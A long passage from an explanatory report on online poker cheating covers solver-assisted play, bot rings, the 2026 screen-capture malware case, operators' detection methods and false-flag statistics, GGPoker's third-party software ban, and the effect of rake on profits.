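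Payment records, which players' hand histories don't include, could help show whether insiders or outsiders ran the accounts. An outside owner has to deposit real money and withdraw any winnings, while an operator can credit its own accounts without a deposit. If most of the 11,469 accounts had received chips with no matching payment, that would be hard to explain without the involvement of somebody inside the company. Ordinary deposits and withdrawals from thousands of accounts would suggest outsiders, though staff might still have known.

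### QQPK's response

In its investigation report, QQPK promised $300,000 in remediation. If it divided the money equally among the 6.5 million hands that the analyst attributed to people, a player would get about $46 for every 1,000 hands. The reports do not say how QQPK will divide the money or how it arrived at the amount. Without knowing the entry fees and prizes, nobody outside the company can tell whether $300,000 covers what the bots won.

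The 724 bans equal 28% of the number of accounts the forum players flagged and 6% of the number on the analyst's list, although some of the banned accounts may be on neither list. QQPK may have banned only the accounts it had the strongest evidence against, and Patrickson calls the bans a "first sweep". The total is more than twice the 277 bans partypoker announced in April 2019. If the analyst's list is accurate, more than 10,000 bot accounts were still open after the QQPK bans.

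QQPK also said it would repeat the analyst's work using its own server records and publish a fuller report on October 17, 2026. Mullan's article, published three days after that date, does not say whether the report came out. The forum investigators had asked for an independent security review. Independence would matter most on ownership, since QQPK would otherwise be investigating itself.

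## Players who consult a solver during play

A player who uses real-time assistance (RTA) sits at the screen and clicks every button himself, but takes his decisions from a solver. He needs only his own identity, whereas whoever opened the thousands of suspected bot accounts at QQPK needed a great many.

### From paper charts to automatic advice

The simplest aid is a starting-hand chart, a grid of the 169 types of starting hand that marks which ones to play from each seat. It takes a second to read but is no help after the flop.

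For the later rounds, players can use stored solutions, which someone makes beforehand by running a solver on common situations and saving the results. During a hand, the player selects the seats and the betting so far, enters the flop and looks up his own cards. The solution might be to bet a third of the pot 60% of the time and check the other 40%. Strictly, he should draw a random number to choose between them. Both actions earn the same against an equilibrium opponent, so he could always bet, but an opponent who noticed the habit could exploit it.

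A player can also run the solver on the hand in progress. That gives him an answer for the actual pot, stacks and bets, but he has to type them in, guess both players' ranges and wait for the result. The wait is longest on the flop, when 2,352 sequences of turn and river cards are still possible, and shortest on the river, when no cards are left to come.

Newer tools read the game directly, so the player doesn't have to type in each hand. GTO Hero advertised one on Reddit in January 2025, and Britain's advertising regulator, the ASA, later ruled on the ad. The user shares his screen, and the app follows the game and shows the solution whenever it is his turn. It differs from a bot only in that the user does the clicking.

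GTO Hero argued that looking up solutions is not inherently cheating, because customers might be playing against a computer, playing without money or using a site that allows it. Its website also told customers not to use the app during live play. The ASA still stopped the ad, though not the app itself. It found the ad misleading because it showed what looked like a real-money game and a voiceover promised that making money from poker had "never been so easy".

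Pokerati, a poker news site, considers charts and solvers good study tools and says automatic tools are made for cheating. This distinction is slightly too simple, because GTO Hero's app can also review a recording of an old game and mark the user's mistakes.

PokerSkill's *RTA (real-time assistance)* defines real-time assistance to include advice from other people while a hand is still in progress. Players call it ghosting when a stronger player secretly makes the decisions on someone else's account.

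### Which aids a site permits

Sites have found it hard to define how much help a chart may give. In 2015, PokerStars allowed simple charts that showed whether to raise or fold when nobody had yet entered the pot, according to *Pokerstars Card Set*, a repost of a news report from the time. The charts were not allowed to show how to respond to a raise or how often to take each action. All of a player's material had to fit on nine grids, enough for one per seat at a nine-player table.

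Later rules are stricter. By March 2025 GGPoker forbade charts of any kind during play, according to *Fedor Holz Says WSOP Bans Are Coming for Online Poker Cheaters*. This ban is easier to explain to customers than the PokerStars rule, but no easier to enforce against a player with a paper chart on the desk. A player who has memorized the chart can also make the same plays without breaking the rule.

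Some restrictions concern information about opponents rather than strategy. The iPoker network, which several sites share, disables some features of the tracking program Hand2Note at its tables, according to Red Star Poker's *Prohibited software during poker games*. One disabled feature automatically color-coded each opponent as a weak player or a regular. Against weak opponents, this information could be worth more than equilibrium advice.

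### What the human adds

An assisted player passes a site's identity checks with his real identity, and his mouse movements, breaks and chat are human. He can also build a history at higher stakes, where the regulars know each other and would look closely at a winning stranger. He can pick his tables too, sitting down when a rich amateur does and leaving when the amateur leaves.

The higher stakes matter most. The hypothetical bot in the BF Corp example won 2 bb/100 over 4,000 hands a day, or $80 a day at a $1 big blind. Suppose an assisted player wins 5 bb/100 but plays only 400 hands a day. With a single account, he makes $20 a day at the same stakes, matches the bot's $80 at a $4 big blind, and makes $400 at a $20 big blind.

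A player may not need much help from a solver to make a profit. Suppose he breaks even on his own, consults a solver once every 20 hands, and gains an average of one big blind each time from a better decision. That adds five big blinds per 100 hands (5 bb/100). He plays the other 95 hands in his own style, mistakes included, which also makes the account look more ordinary.

But an assisted player who wants to double his income would have to move up in stakes again or recruit others, whereas a bot's owner can run twice as many accounts. The assisted player's results also depend more on luck. Over 400 hands at a $20 big blind, they typically vary by $4,000 in either direction, ten times his average profit, so he needs a large bankroll or backers who will fund him for a share of his winnings.

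### Where the help runs out

A player has only seconds to act, and someone playing four tables may face two or three decisions at once. Looking up a stored solution is faster than computing one during the hand, but it works only if the situation is in the database.

A six-player table has 15 pairs of seats. If the database covers pots with one raise and pots with two for each pair, it has 30 starting points. There are 1,755 different flops, counting those that differ only in the names of the suits as one, so a full set for a single stack size needs 52,650 solutions. With a smaller collection, the player has to use the most similar flop and accept some error. Stacks keep changing in tournaments, and covering ten stack sizes would take more than half a million solutions. Including pots with three or more players would take many more.

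The advice also depends on the range of hands the solver assigns to the opponent. If it assigns him the best 15% of hands when he raises, but he raises with half of all hands, the recommended folds are too cautious. Pokerati claims that a human can do little to beat tools that play equilibrium poker. Even if that were true of a perfect two-player strategy, the tool's user can misread the table or enter the wrong ranges, and he still pays rake.

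Equilibrium play also wins less from recreational players than play adapted to their mistakes would, as the river example showed. A person who sees that an opponent never folds can ignore the solver when it recommends a bluff. An assisted player who knows when to overrule the software may therefore earn more than it would by itself.

### The accusation against Fedor Kruse

In 2020 the housemates of the German player Fedor Kruse accused him of using a solver during online cash games. They said he had a "dream machine", which *GGPoker bans 40 accounts for using Real Time Assistance* (2020) describes as a database of thousands of presolved situations.

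*GGPoker Responds to Cheating Scandal With Bans and Warnings* (2020) puts the player's alleged winnings from consulting a solver at $90,000, much of it from games on GGPoker's network. He had reportedly moved from $0.50/$1 tables to high stakes in less than a year, and played one session at $200/$400. His backers supplied the list of games and eventually also reported him.

The housemates said that when they confronted Kruse, he admitted it and promised to stop, but kept playing high stakes. They published screenshots of private messages. In some of those reproduced in *Fedor Kruse*, a web repost of the story, he tells them that he wants to play $1/$2 games "without machine". In another, he warns a housemate that the regulars will destroy him if he plays without it. The two press reports on GGPoker's response include no public reply from Kruse, so his side is known only through messages his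 accusers chose to publish.

The money is weak evidence either way. At a $400 big blind, $90,000 is 225 big blinds, which luck alone could easily produce in 500 hands. At a $10 big blind, it is 9,000 big blinds, and someone winning 5 bb/100 would need 180,000 hands to make it. A lucky player with backers' money can also climb quickly through the stakes. The messages are much better evidence if they are genuine, since an honest player has no reason to promise to play without a machine, but they don't show how many hands he played with one.

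### GGPoker's 40 bans

GGPoker announced on September 30, 2020 that it had banned 40 accounts for using RTA and warned 40 others. It confiscated $1,175,305 from 13 of the banned accounts, to be returned to players. The site did not name Kruse, and neither press report places his account among the 40.

GGPoker's seizures average about $90,400 for each of the 13 accounts, or about $29,400 when spread over all 40 bans. The second figure is 11 times the $2,653 per account that partypoker reported in April 2019, which was also an average over every account it closed.

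Some of that gap probably exists because assisted players play for higher stakes and need more money on the site to cover bad runs. Seized balances don't measure profits, so the gap doesn't show that assisted players won 11 times as much as partypoker's bots. The press reports don't explain why GGPoker took nothing from the other 27 accounts, which may have been empty or involved milder offences. It is a coincidence that the average is so close to Kruse's alleged $90,000 in winnings.

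One large account can also distort an average across only 13 accounts. According to Card Player, Ali Imsirovic, a leading tournament professional, said in a 2023 video that GGPoker had seized $320,000 from him. If one of the 13 accounts had held that much, the other 12 would have averaged about $71,000.

His case also shows that these offences can overlap. Other players had accused him of using several accounts, ghosting and RTA, and in the video he admitted to using several accounts. Card Player reports that the professional Justin Bonomo told followers he had heard that the players GGPoker banned had done anything from reading preflop charts to colluding with a group of players they backed, who were also using RTA. If this secondhand claim is right, some people had expanded beyond a single account.

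GGPoker insisted in 2020 that real-time assistance "is detectable". It said it first checked whether a player had played equilibrium poker, then looked at other factors to decide whether the player had help. Barry Carter of the website PokerStrategy worried that the best honest players come so close to equilibrium that a crude system would flag them too.

A known professional caught using a solver risks being barred from live events as well as losing his balance. He passes identity checks under his real name, which he cannot replace if he is banned. GGPoker closed another 31 accounts in March 2025, and Fedor Holz, a professional who serves as its integrity ambassador, said the plan was to bar their owners from the World Series of Poker (WSOP), which GGPoker had bought the year before. GGPoker had not officially confirmed this. Imsirovic had already been turned away from live events, and a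 Houston poker room had refunded his entry and banned him.

### A suspension in Michigan

On October 19, 2024, Kevin Ruscitti won a $500 online tournament and his first WSOP bracelet, the prize for winning an official event in the series. WSOP Online suspended his account within days. Other Michigan players had spent weeks collecting what they considered evidence that he used RTA, which he denied.

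Ryan Hiller, one of the accusers, told PokerNews that Ruscitti had "basically bragged" to other players about using it. Hiller also noticed that Ruscitti, who usually acted at once, sometimes took 30 extra seconds on the river and then bet one and a half times the pot. The group ran his hands through a check from the training company GTO Wizard, which shows whether someone looked up a matching situation while the hand was in progress, and some hands came back positive.

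Each piece of this evidence has an innocent explanation. Honest players also slow down for hard decisions such as a big river bet. The check can also produce false positives, and testing more hands produces more of them. If it wrongly flagged one hand in 100, a group that tested 300 hands would expect three hits against an honest player. According to Card Player's *World Series of Poker Michigan Player Suspended After RTA Use Alleged* (2024), the professional Matt Berkey said that two of the three published screenshots were unrelated to the hands in question. He also said he would want dozens of matching checks before accusing anyone in public.

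Cherish Andrews, who finished second to Ruscitti, checked hands from the tournament and found no matches. She said she did not know whether he had cheated, but objected that WSOP Online had acted only after he won a bracelet.

Ruscitti called himself "a wild player" and said he had played 12 hours a day for four years. He attributed the accusations to resentment of his success and expected to get his account back after sending in identity documents. *WSOP Online Addresses RTA Concerns* reports that WSOP Online asked players not to "rush to judgment" on incomplete information. None of these articles gives the result of the investigation, so the suspension is not evidence that he used a solver.

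### Disputes at Americas Cardroom

Early in 2025 Nacho Barbero, an Argentine professional sponsored by Americas Cardroom, posted a picture on Instagram showing GTO Wizard open between his poker tables. He said he had been checking hands for players he backed. Americas Cardroom first dismissed the matter, calling him a "goofball", then investigated and cleared him. It said he had never used RTA for his own "or any other player's" decisions during live hands, according to *Internal Investigation Finds No RTA Use from ACR Poker Pro Nacho Barbero*. Advising another player during a hand would also be RTA.

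Barbero had offered his hands for review. Emils reports in *What Happened In Barbero's RTA Saga?* that Patrick Leonard, a professional who once represented partypoker, reviewed 1,300 hands from the session and found that Barbero had departed from equilibrium in 40% of them. Leonard concluded that Barbero had not used the program to gain an edge.

This is good evidence against constant use, especially since many poker decisions are easy folds that any competent player gets right. It is much weaker evidence against occasional use. If Barbero had followed the solver in 30 of the 1,300 hands, his overall agreement with equilibrium would have risen by only about one percentage point. There is no sign that he did, but nobody could detect it from an average over a whole session.

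Within weeks an Instagram user drew attention to a picture from January 2024 that appeared to show a strategy chart open while Ebony Kenney, another of the site's professionals, was playing. *Another Goofball?* treats the chart as RTA. *Poker Fans Slam Ebony Kenney ACRs Response to RTA Controversy* reports that Americas Cardroom again found no wrongdoing and that many players were unconvinced. In both cases the site was judging someone it paid to promote it, which is a reason to want an outside review, and Leonard's analysis was close to one in Barbero's case.

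The September 2026 dispute was about seeing hidden cards, not consulting a solver. Richards (2026) reports in *Superuser Scandal* that a security researcher alleged attackers had used third-party software to view the screens of around 30 high-stakes players over two years. One of the accounts involved belonged to a player named Paul Gregg. Ignacio Moron, a Spanish professional, believes he lost between $100,000 and $200,000 to that account, including $60,000 in 15 minutes. One site, which Richards does not name, reportedly banned the account, confiscated $100,000 and refunded players.

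Americas Cardroom (2026), however, reviewed about 200,000 of Gregg's hands on its own network and found no evidence that he could see anyone's cards there. It closed his account anyway, citing information from other operators. The allegation about other sites remains unproven.

Americas Cardroom also announced that from November 4 its software would by default block the screen-capture methods the company knows about. This should help a player whose computer has been compromised. It will not stop players from sharing their own screens with an app like GTO Hero's, because they can turn the protection off.

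### The laptop at the 2024 Main Event

In July 2024 Jonathan Tamayo won the WSOP Main Event, a live tournament, and its $10 million first prize after repeatedly leaving the final table between hands to talk to friends. One of them, the professional player Dominik Nitsche, had a laptop and appeared in photographs to be running poker software on it. Card Player (2024) cautions that it is not clear what was on the screen.

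Tournament director Jack Effel said Tamayo and his friends broke no WSOP rule, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *WSOP makes rule changes following last year’s Main Event controversy*. Effel had once stopped a player from using a chart during a hand, but the WSOP allowed coaching between hands. Friends commonly watched the delayed broadcast, which shows the hole cards, and told a player what an opponent had held in an earlier pot. A solver also shows how both players should have played the hand, in time for the next similar one. *The Tamayo Rule* reports that Tamayo told a podcast he would accept a rule change.

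Starting with the 2025 series, players and spectators may no longer use charts, apps, artificial intelligence or other electronic help in the tournament room if it could give a player an advantage. Spectators may not coach an active player, in speech or by message. Players must put away even approved devices once only three tables remain.

Nevada law might not prohibit every aid that players consult during play. A state statute bans devices and software that give a player an advantage, but according to a legal column in Card Player, it is aimed at machines that predict results from earlier play, such as the computers blackjack players once strapped to their legs to count cards. On that interpretation, a printed poker chart would be legal, and only the tournament's own rules would prohibit it.

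## How operators detect cheating, and GGPoker's 2026 software ban

Online operators can't watch players as officials can at a live final table, so they infer cheating from records of who opened an account, what device it runs on, when each click came and how the player played every hand. Most of this evidence can have an innocent explanation, so a site usually needs more than one kind before it can safely close an account.

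### What each kind of evidence can show

Shared documents, addresses and payment methods are good evidence that one person controls several accounts. Americas Cardroom found another 25 accounts through their links to eight that it banned for collusion. But a couple who share an address and a bank card leave the same records as one person with two accounts. Similarly, RadarOnline's *How Online Poker Sites Catch Cheats and Collusion* (2026) notes that two people who often play at the same tables may be colluding or may be friends. The article mentions a research system that looked for collusion by combining players' social ties with how they played, which should be stronger evidence than either alone.

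Device checks look for the software itself. GeoComply's *Poker Integrity*, a page advertising a verification company's services to poker sites, lists injected code and traces of a virtual machine among the signs of a bot. It claims that similar checks can reveal solvers and remote-access tools. Catching a program reading the cards and clicking the buttons is close to proof of cheating. Finding a program on the computer proves much less, because a solver may be there for study and a remote-access tool may belong to an employer. In the malware case that came to light in September 2026, a remote-access program on a player's computer was a sign that the player was a likely victim.

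Sites also record the time of each action and how long each account plays. One unaided person cannot play 22 hours a day for a month, although two people sharing an account could. These records mostly help detect bots, because a player using RTA still does the clicking himself.

A bot ring often runs one program on many accounts, so the accounts play alike. In 2010, PokerTableRatings found ten PokerStars bots by comparing six playing statistics. Honest players can also match by chance, especially on a large site. A site with 100,000 accounts has about five billion pairs to compare, so if any two honest players had a one-in-a-million chance of matching, the search would turn up about 5,000 innocent pairs. Ten accounts that all match each other are much harder to explain by chance, though ten people who learned from the same course might play nearly alike.

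Close agreement with a solver is the main statistical evidence of RTA, much as agreement with an engine is in chess. A fair comparison leaves out easy decisions, which everybody gets right, and allows for situations where the solver mixes two actions. Suppose an honest expert agrees with the solver on 85% of the remaining difficult decisions, and someone copying it agrees on 97%, misreading the table on the rest. Over 200 of these decisions, the expert would agree about 170 times, give or take five, and the copier about 194 times. A site that flagged everyone with at least 190 agreements would catch about 96% of such copiers and flag almost no such experts.

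Honest players who study hardest are the most likely to be mistaken for cheats. A player who has spent years practicing with a solver might agree with it on 92% of difficult decisions, and would then reach 190 matches by luck about 7% of the time. Barry Carter of PokerStrategy raised this worry about GGPoker's methods in 2020, and it has grown as more players have trained with solvers.

Superusers leave different evidence. The operator can see everybody's hole cards, including folded ones, so it can check whether a player's decisions depend on cards he should not have seen. In the river example from the start, a superuser gets every decision right, while an honest player at equilibrium is right half the time and would get 30 in a row right about once in a billion attempts. Real opponents give away information through their betting, so a perceptive player will be right more than half the time,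 but far from always.

Operators need more hands to detect cheating from win rates alone. Suppose 100,000 break-even players each play 5,000 hands. About 135 of them will win more than 42 bb/100 by luck, so a superuser who wins 50 bb/100 is hard to distinguish from the luckiest players. If everyone plays 20,000 hands, a break-even player will almost never win more than 35 bb/100, and the superuser stands out. A bot that wins 2 bb/100 never stands out, because many honest players win more than that.

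Players' reports are useful because opponents notice strange plays that a site's statistics may miss, but players also complain about honest winners. According to Richards, CoinPoker ambassador Patrick Leonard wrote that a group of around 100 players had told poker sites they suspected the account at the center of the malware case. Those complaints were worth investigating, but many of the players had probably seen the same results, so their complaints were not 100 independent pieces of evidence.

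### Why many flags are wrong

Suppose that 1,000 of a site's 100,000 accounts belong to cheats, and that a test flags 95% of cheats and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest players. It will catch 950 cheats and miss 50, but it will also flag 495 of the 99,000 honest players. About a third of the flags will be wrong, despite the low error rate, because honest players far outnumber cheats.

The same test does much worse if cheating is rarer:

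| Cheats among 100,000 accounts | Cheats flagged | Honest players flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 475 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 495 | 34% |
| 100 | 95 | about 500 | 84% |

A site does not know in advance which row describes it. If it bans everyone the test flags, it cannot find out by counting bans, because the count includes players flagged by mistake.

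The mistakes also fall unevenly. If 2,000 of the 99,000 honest players have studied solvers intensively and the test wrongly flags 7% of them, they account for 140 of the 495 wrong flags, or 28%, although they make up only 2% of honest players. They are also likely to have the most money on the site and the most to lose from a public accusation.

A second check helps a great deal if it uses a different kind of evidence. Suppose investigators examine the 1,445 flagged accounts for signs of prohibited software and find them for 90% of the cheats and 2% of the honest players. That leaves 855 cheats and about ten honest players. But if the second check is another measure of how well someone plays, it may flag 40% of the honest players along with the same number of cheats. Then 198 of the 1,053 remaining accounts, or nearly one in five, belong to honest players.

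Sites also test repeatedly. If a site ran the test every month and each month's errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 5,800 of the 99,000 honest players at least once in a year. The real number would be lower, because the test would repeatedly flag the same honest players with unusual styles.

### Review and appeal

Whether a banned player can get an outside review depends on where he plays. Pennsylvania gives him 30 days to appeal to the state's gaming board before a licensed operator can keep his money. That procedure does not cover GGPoker, which holds no supplier or manufacturer approval in any regulated US poker market, according to Miller (2026), in *GGPoker's Dec. 1 third-party tool ban arrives*. The company obtained a manufacturer license in Pennsylvania in 2021 but later withdrew it.

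Britain requires independent test houses to check gambling software against its technical standards. The Gambling Commission explained this in reply to a freedom-of-information request for GGPoker's integrity report and certificates. Such tests can show that a site deals cards fairly, but not whether it was right to ban a particular customer.

Elsewhere the operator usually reviews its own decision. It has the best records, but it also has reasons to avoid embarrassment and, in some cases, to keep a good customer. Outside review has mostly been informal, as when Leonard analyzed 1,300 of Nacho Barbero's hands. A player with no famous friends and no regulator can only send the site documents and an explanation, which it may not read.

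### Matching solver lookups to hands

The training company GTO Wizard has records of what its customers looked up and when, which poker sites lack. GGPoker used these records when it closed 31 accounts in early 2025 under a new partnership with the company. GTO Wizard helped GGPoker identify players who were using its program suspiciously during live play, according to a news item reposted on a page called *Recommended VPN for Global Internet Access*.

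The partnership included Fair Play Check, a tool that lets users see whether someone solved a particular board on GTO Wizard within a set period. A match matters most if the lookup came after the cards appeared and before the player acted.

A match is stronger evidence when it covers more of the board. There are 22,100 possible flops. If customers look up 200 random flops during the period, the chance that one of them is the exact flop being checked is about 0.9%. If the check distinguishes only the 1,755 types of flop, the chance rises to about 11%. If both the exact flop and the exact turn card have to match, the chance falls to about one in 5,400. GTO Wizard's real traffic could be much higher or lower than in this example, and customers do not choose boards at random.

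Suppose each hand has a 1% chance of an accidental match, and a check of 100 hands finds ten matches. Chance alone would produce ten or more about once in 13 million such checks, so this would be very strong evidence that somebody was looking up those hands. However, that person could be an opponent at the same table or a friend watching a stream, and honest players also look up hands as soon as they finish playing them. Investigators therefore need the exact time of each lookup and the customer account behind it. The company presumably has this information, but an accuser using the public tool does not.

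This is why the check gives GGPoker stronger evidence than it gave the Michigan players who accused Kevin Ruscitti. A check that finds nothing, as Cherish Andrews's did, isn't conclusive either, because it covers only one company's service.

### Cards exposed through table software

The largest detection failure of 2026 involved seeing opponents' hidden cards rather than using solvers. Superusers at Absolute Poker and Ultimate Bet had exploited the sites' internal systems in the 2000s, but later cases involved players' own computers. BBC's *Poker players targeted by card-watching malware* describes a program from before 2026 that the security company ESET found in software meant to help people play better. The program let its creators see a victim's cards and then join his game.

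The 2026 case came to light on September 25, when a professional player was using Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to help with a crashed database of his past hands. WIRED, which investigated the case, calls him Alex. Claude noticed a remote-access program that Alex had not knowingly installed. Infobae reports that Claude identified 11 occasions when the program had captured his screen, all while he was playing at Americas Cardroom. Alex compared these with his records and found that the same opponent had been at his table in ten of the 11 sessions. He estimates that he lost about $30,000.

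According to CzechCrunch's *Hacker tiše připravil hráče o miliony. Děsivě důmyslný podvod odhalila umělá inteligence*, the assistant inferred the captures from visual glitches that screen sharing leaves behind, so the count of 11 could be off. The match with one opponent is still striking, though how striking depends on how often the two normally played together, which the reports do not give. If the opponent was in one of every five of Alex's sessions, chance would put him in at least ten of the 11 about once in a million times. If he was in half of them, it would happen about once in 170 times, and even that is weaker evidence than it seems, because Alex could have noticed any regular opponent with such a record. The opponent's public results were also far better than those of the best professionals.

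The attacker allegedly tampered with two programs, Jurojin and IntuitiveTables, that help professionals manage many tables at once. Players received the malicious code through official downloads or updates. Miller reports that, according to Jurojin, an attacker sometimes replaced the update sent to one group of its users between June 2025 and January 2026.

WIRED's sources say the software reached more than 1,000 users, but it spied only on selected players, mostly high-stakes regulars. Early reports mentioned about 30 victims, while WIRED reported hundreds of targets. The sources estimated the losses at $1.5 million to $4 million, mainly at GGPoker and Americas Cardroom, but they did not base this on a published count of hands. If the average loss were $30,000, there would be 50 to 133 victims. There could be fewer, since Ignacio Moron alone believes he lost more than $90,000. No prosecutor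 has charged anyone.

### What the sites saw

CoinPoker removed the suspect before anyone had publicly connected him with malware. Engadget's *Hacker may have stolen millions in a malware attack* reports that one service acted on his abnormally high win rate and the way he played. That description matches CoinPoker's account of its own ban. According to Leonard, the suspect had been on the site for less than a week. That may be only a few thousand hands, too few for a win rate alone to be strong evidence, so his decisions in particular hands probably mattered more. Leonard wrote that "it was obvious he had more information than other players", though the site did not know how he got it.

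Infobae reports that CoinPoker returned more than $100,000 to players. This is between 2.5% and 7% of the estimated losses across all sites. The company's spokesman, Mario Mosböck, said it had interviewed the suspect on camera in February 2025 and had warned Americas Cardroom, which did not reply. CoinPoker's staff have an interest in making their site look better than its competitors, and they have given different dates for the ban. Even so, the refund and the early closure of his account are the best evidence that a site could have caught this player from his results and his play.

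Other players had also noticed his results, but they thought he was secretly using a solver. CzechCrunch reports that nobody suspected a hacker. A high win rate shows that something may be wrong, but not what. A site looking for RTA might clear a superuser because he would make calls and folds that no solver recommends, even though they kept turning out right.

The poker coach Patrick Howard reported statistically abnormal results to GGPoker in early September 2026 and got no answer. After the case became public, GGPoker told him there had been no conclusive evidence at the time. It later said it had traced funds from the accused player to an account at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and had asked for restrictions on it. Mediafax's *Un hacker a trișat la poker online* adds that GGPoker passed information to the authorities. Another poker site, ClubWPT Gold, banned an account and refunded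 one player.

Americas Cardroom, by contrast, found no evidence that anyone had used knowledge of hole cards in games on its own network. It had reviewed more than two million hands from players whose computers had the remote-access program, along with the suspect's own hands. On October 18 it emailed players that there would be no refunds.

A review of two million hands could still miss this cheating, because a cheat would have had an advantage only while he was watching an opponent's screen. If he saw an opponent's cards in a tenth of his 200,000 hands, won 50 bb/100 in those and broke even in the rest, his overall win rate would be 5 bb/100, the same as a strong honest professional's. A useful review would compare the hands he played during a screen capture with his other hands against the same people. Americas Cardroom did not explain in its announcement how it tested the hands or how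 much cheating the test could have missed.

Alex's evidence concerns Americas Cardroom specifically. The captures could have happened without affecting the results, for instance if the opponent watched but gained little, and Alex's reconstruction is a private player's work rather than a forensic report. But the site has not reconciled its finding with his. *Online Poker Cheating Scandal May Have Cost Players Up to $4M* (Conneller, 2026) reports that some players question the site's conclusions. An outside analyst with the 11 sessions and all the hole cards could probably determine much more.

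### What GGPoker banned

On October 15, 2026, GGPoker announced a ban on all third-party poker software, effective that day. According to Patrickson's *GGPoker Third-Party Software Ban*, the first list had five products: Jurojin, StarsCaption and the tracking programs PokerTracker 4, Holdem Manager 3 and Hand2Note. A catch-all line covered everything else. The company later extended the list to ten, adding IntuitiveTables and AutoHotkey, a general program for automating keystrokes, among others. Ordinary window managers such as PowerToys are still allowed because they only move windows.

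From December 1, GGPoker planned to scan for banned programs automatically and warn players who had one open. Players who ignored the warning could be suspended temporarily or banned permanently, according to USPoker's *GGPoker sets Dec. 1 for ban on PokerTracker 4* (2026). This plan was clearer than the October 15 announcement, which had no scale of penalties, warning period or route for appeals. On November 14, when Miller wrote about the ban, enforcement had not begun, so there were no figures on how many players the scans caught or how many complained of mistakes.

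Reports disagree about how much the ban changed. Mitchell (2026), in *GGPoker Bans HUDs, Adds Security Measures for Players*, lists heads-up displays (HUDs), which show statistics on opponents at the table, among the newly banned tools. Patrickson writes that GGPoker never allowed any HUD except its own. USPoker calls the ban the end of a long-standing allowance, but also cites a report that players already could not use many of the listed programs at GGPoker's tables. The reports agree that people who play on several sites at once can no longer keep a tracker open for another site while they play on GGPoker.

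GGPoker added four optional security features. Screen Guard keeps its tables out of screenshots, recordings and remote-viewing programs. The other three check for suspicious connections, other running programs and tampering with the network. The company also announced a system that flags unusually high win rates. On October 23, it began upgrading its own tools for playing several tables, to replace what players had lost.

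To counter the same attack, Americas Cardroom scheduled ScreenShield, its protection against screen capture, for November 4. The site's network has shared the method with other operators and is considering a wider software ban of its own.

### A safer client and fewer outside checks

The ban makes sense as a response to one route of attack, which is compromising a player's computer through third-party software. A table manager needs broad access to the computer, and its developer may be a small company with weaker security than a major poker site. A professional has to trust the updates to every program he installs, and he can do without the table manager if GGPoker's own software does the same job.

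The ban might not have stopped this attack. The remote-access program ran in the background, and closing Jurojin would not have removed it. Players who use Jurojin on other sites may also leave it installed and close it before opening GGPoker. Screen Guard addresses the theft of cards more directly, but GGPoker made it optional. The company warns that its security features do not protect the whole computer or replace antivirus software.

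Critics are more worried that the ban will hinder independent detection of cheating. Tracking software lets players store and share hand histories, which outsiders have used for years to find cheats. PokerTableRatings found its ten bots using this kind of data, and the analysis of QQPK also relied on it. Shortgo argues that if only operators can see complete records, nobody can independently verify what operators report about themselves.

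GGPoker will take a program off its warning list only after the developer removes all compatibility with its network. This goes further than making players close their trackers during play, which would not by itself stop them from studying their hands afterwards. USPoker interprets the demand to mean that a tool that still reads GGPoker hands stays on the list. Developers whose customers play on many sites therefore have a strong reason to drop support for GGPoker hands, which would make large outside databases much harder to build.

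Large databases of this kind also let professionals quickly pick out the weakest players, and BF Corp trained its program on records of real players' hands. Sharing less data may therefore protect recreational players and deprive bot makers of training material. An operator could keep some of this protection and still allow outside checks by giving complete records to an independent investigator, or by publishing hands after a delay with each player's name replaced by a consistent code. Analysts could then search for accounts that play alike without learning whom to target.

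In the malware case, Alex found his suspected cheat because he had his own hand records to compare with the screen captures. Howard, working from outside GGPoker, found abnormal results and reported them weeks before the public disclosure. GGPoker already had better data than either of them. Its new win-rate system may flag such a player sooner, but it will help only if someone at the company follows up.

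## How rake and the number of players limit profit

Even a cheat whom no site detects can win only what other players lose. Over any set of hands:

winners' total profit = losers' total losses − rake

If the losing players at a table lose $500 in an evening and the site takes $200 in rake, the winners share $300, whether they are professionals, bots or lucky beginners. Better software can increase one player's share of the $300 or make the losing players lose faster, but it doesn't add money to the game.

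The rake can be very large compared with what players win from each other. In the records that Potter van Loon and colleagues bought, accounts at tables with a $2 big blind broke even on average before rake and lost an average of 51 big blinds after it. The operator kept that money, about $23.5 million across 230,098 accounts, less whatever it paid back in rewards. Across all three stakes, roughly 34,000 accounts won money from other players but lost money overall because of the rake.

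A winning player can also start losing without playing any worse if stronger players join. Turner and Fritz (2022) showed in computer simulations that highly skilled players reduce the winnings of less skilled ones. When a strong bot joins a site, some of its profit therefore comes from honest regulars who used to win that money.

### What two large sites charge

PokerStars takes 5% of the pot at most no-limit stakes and 4.5% from $5/$10 upward, according to Poker Influencers' *PokerStars Review*. PokerStars takes nothing if the hand ends before the flop and caps the rake on each pot.

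The rake cap changes much less than the stakes do, so small games are relatively expensive. An older comparison from The Hendon Mob, *What's the rake in big blinds at each level?*, lists PokerStars' cap as $2.80 (2.8 big blinds) at $0.50/$1 and $3 (0.06 big blinds) at $25/$50.

More recent caps for both PokerStars and GGPoker appear in *4-Card PLO Trainer Rake Structures*, a list of settings for a program that teaches pot-limit Omaha. Both sites charge 5% in the games below. Suppose six people play 100 hands, of which 50 end before the flop, 40 produce pots of 15 big blinds and ten produce pots of 100. With a cap of 4 big blinds, the site takes 0.75 from each small pot and 4 from each large one. That is 70 big blinds in total, or 11.7 per player. The same hypothetical pots give these costs under the other caps:

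| Big blind | PokerStars cap | PokerStars rake per player | GGPoker cap | GGPoker rake per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 4 bb | 11.7 bb/100 | 2 bb | 8.3 bb/100 |
| $2 | 1.5 bb | 7.5 bb/100 | 2 bb | 8.3 bb/100 |
| $5 | 0.6 bb | 5.0 bb/100 | 1.5 bb | 7.5 bb/100 |

Hold'em pots differ in size, and the rake caps may differ too, but the low-stakes figure is realistic. *Table & Site Selection*, a guide from the coaching firm Nachos Poker, puts PokerStars' average rake in hold'em at 70.2 bb per 100 hands with a $0.25 big blind and 56.7 with a $1 big blind. These must be totals for the whole table, since someone who folds every hand at a six-player table loses only 25 bb/100. Divided among six players, they come to 11.7 and 9.5 bb/100 each.

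The poker coach BlackRain79 also warns in *Ultimate GGPoker Cheat Sheet 2026 (Free Download)* (2024) that GGPoker's rake is high by industry standards. The Omaha rake caps support this for the two larger games but not for the smallest.

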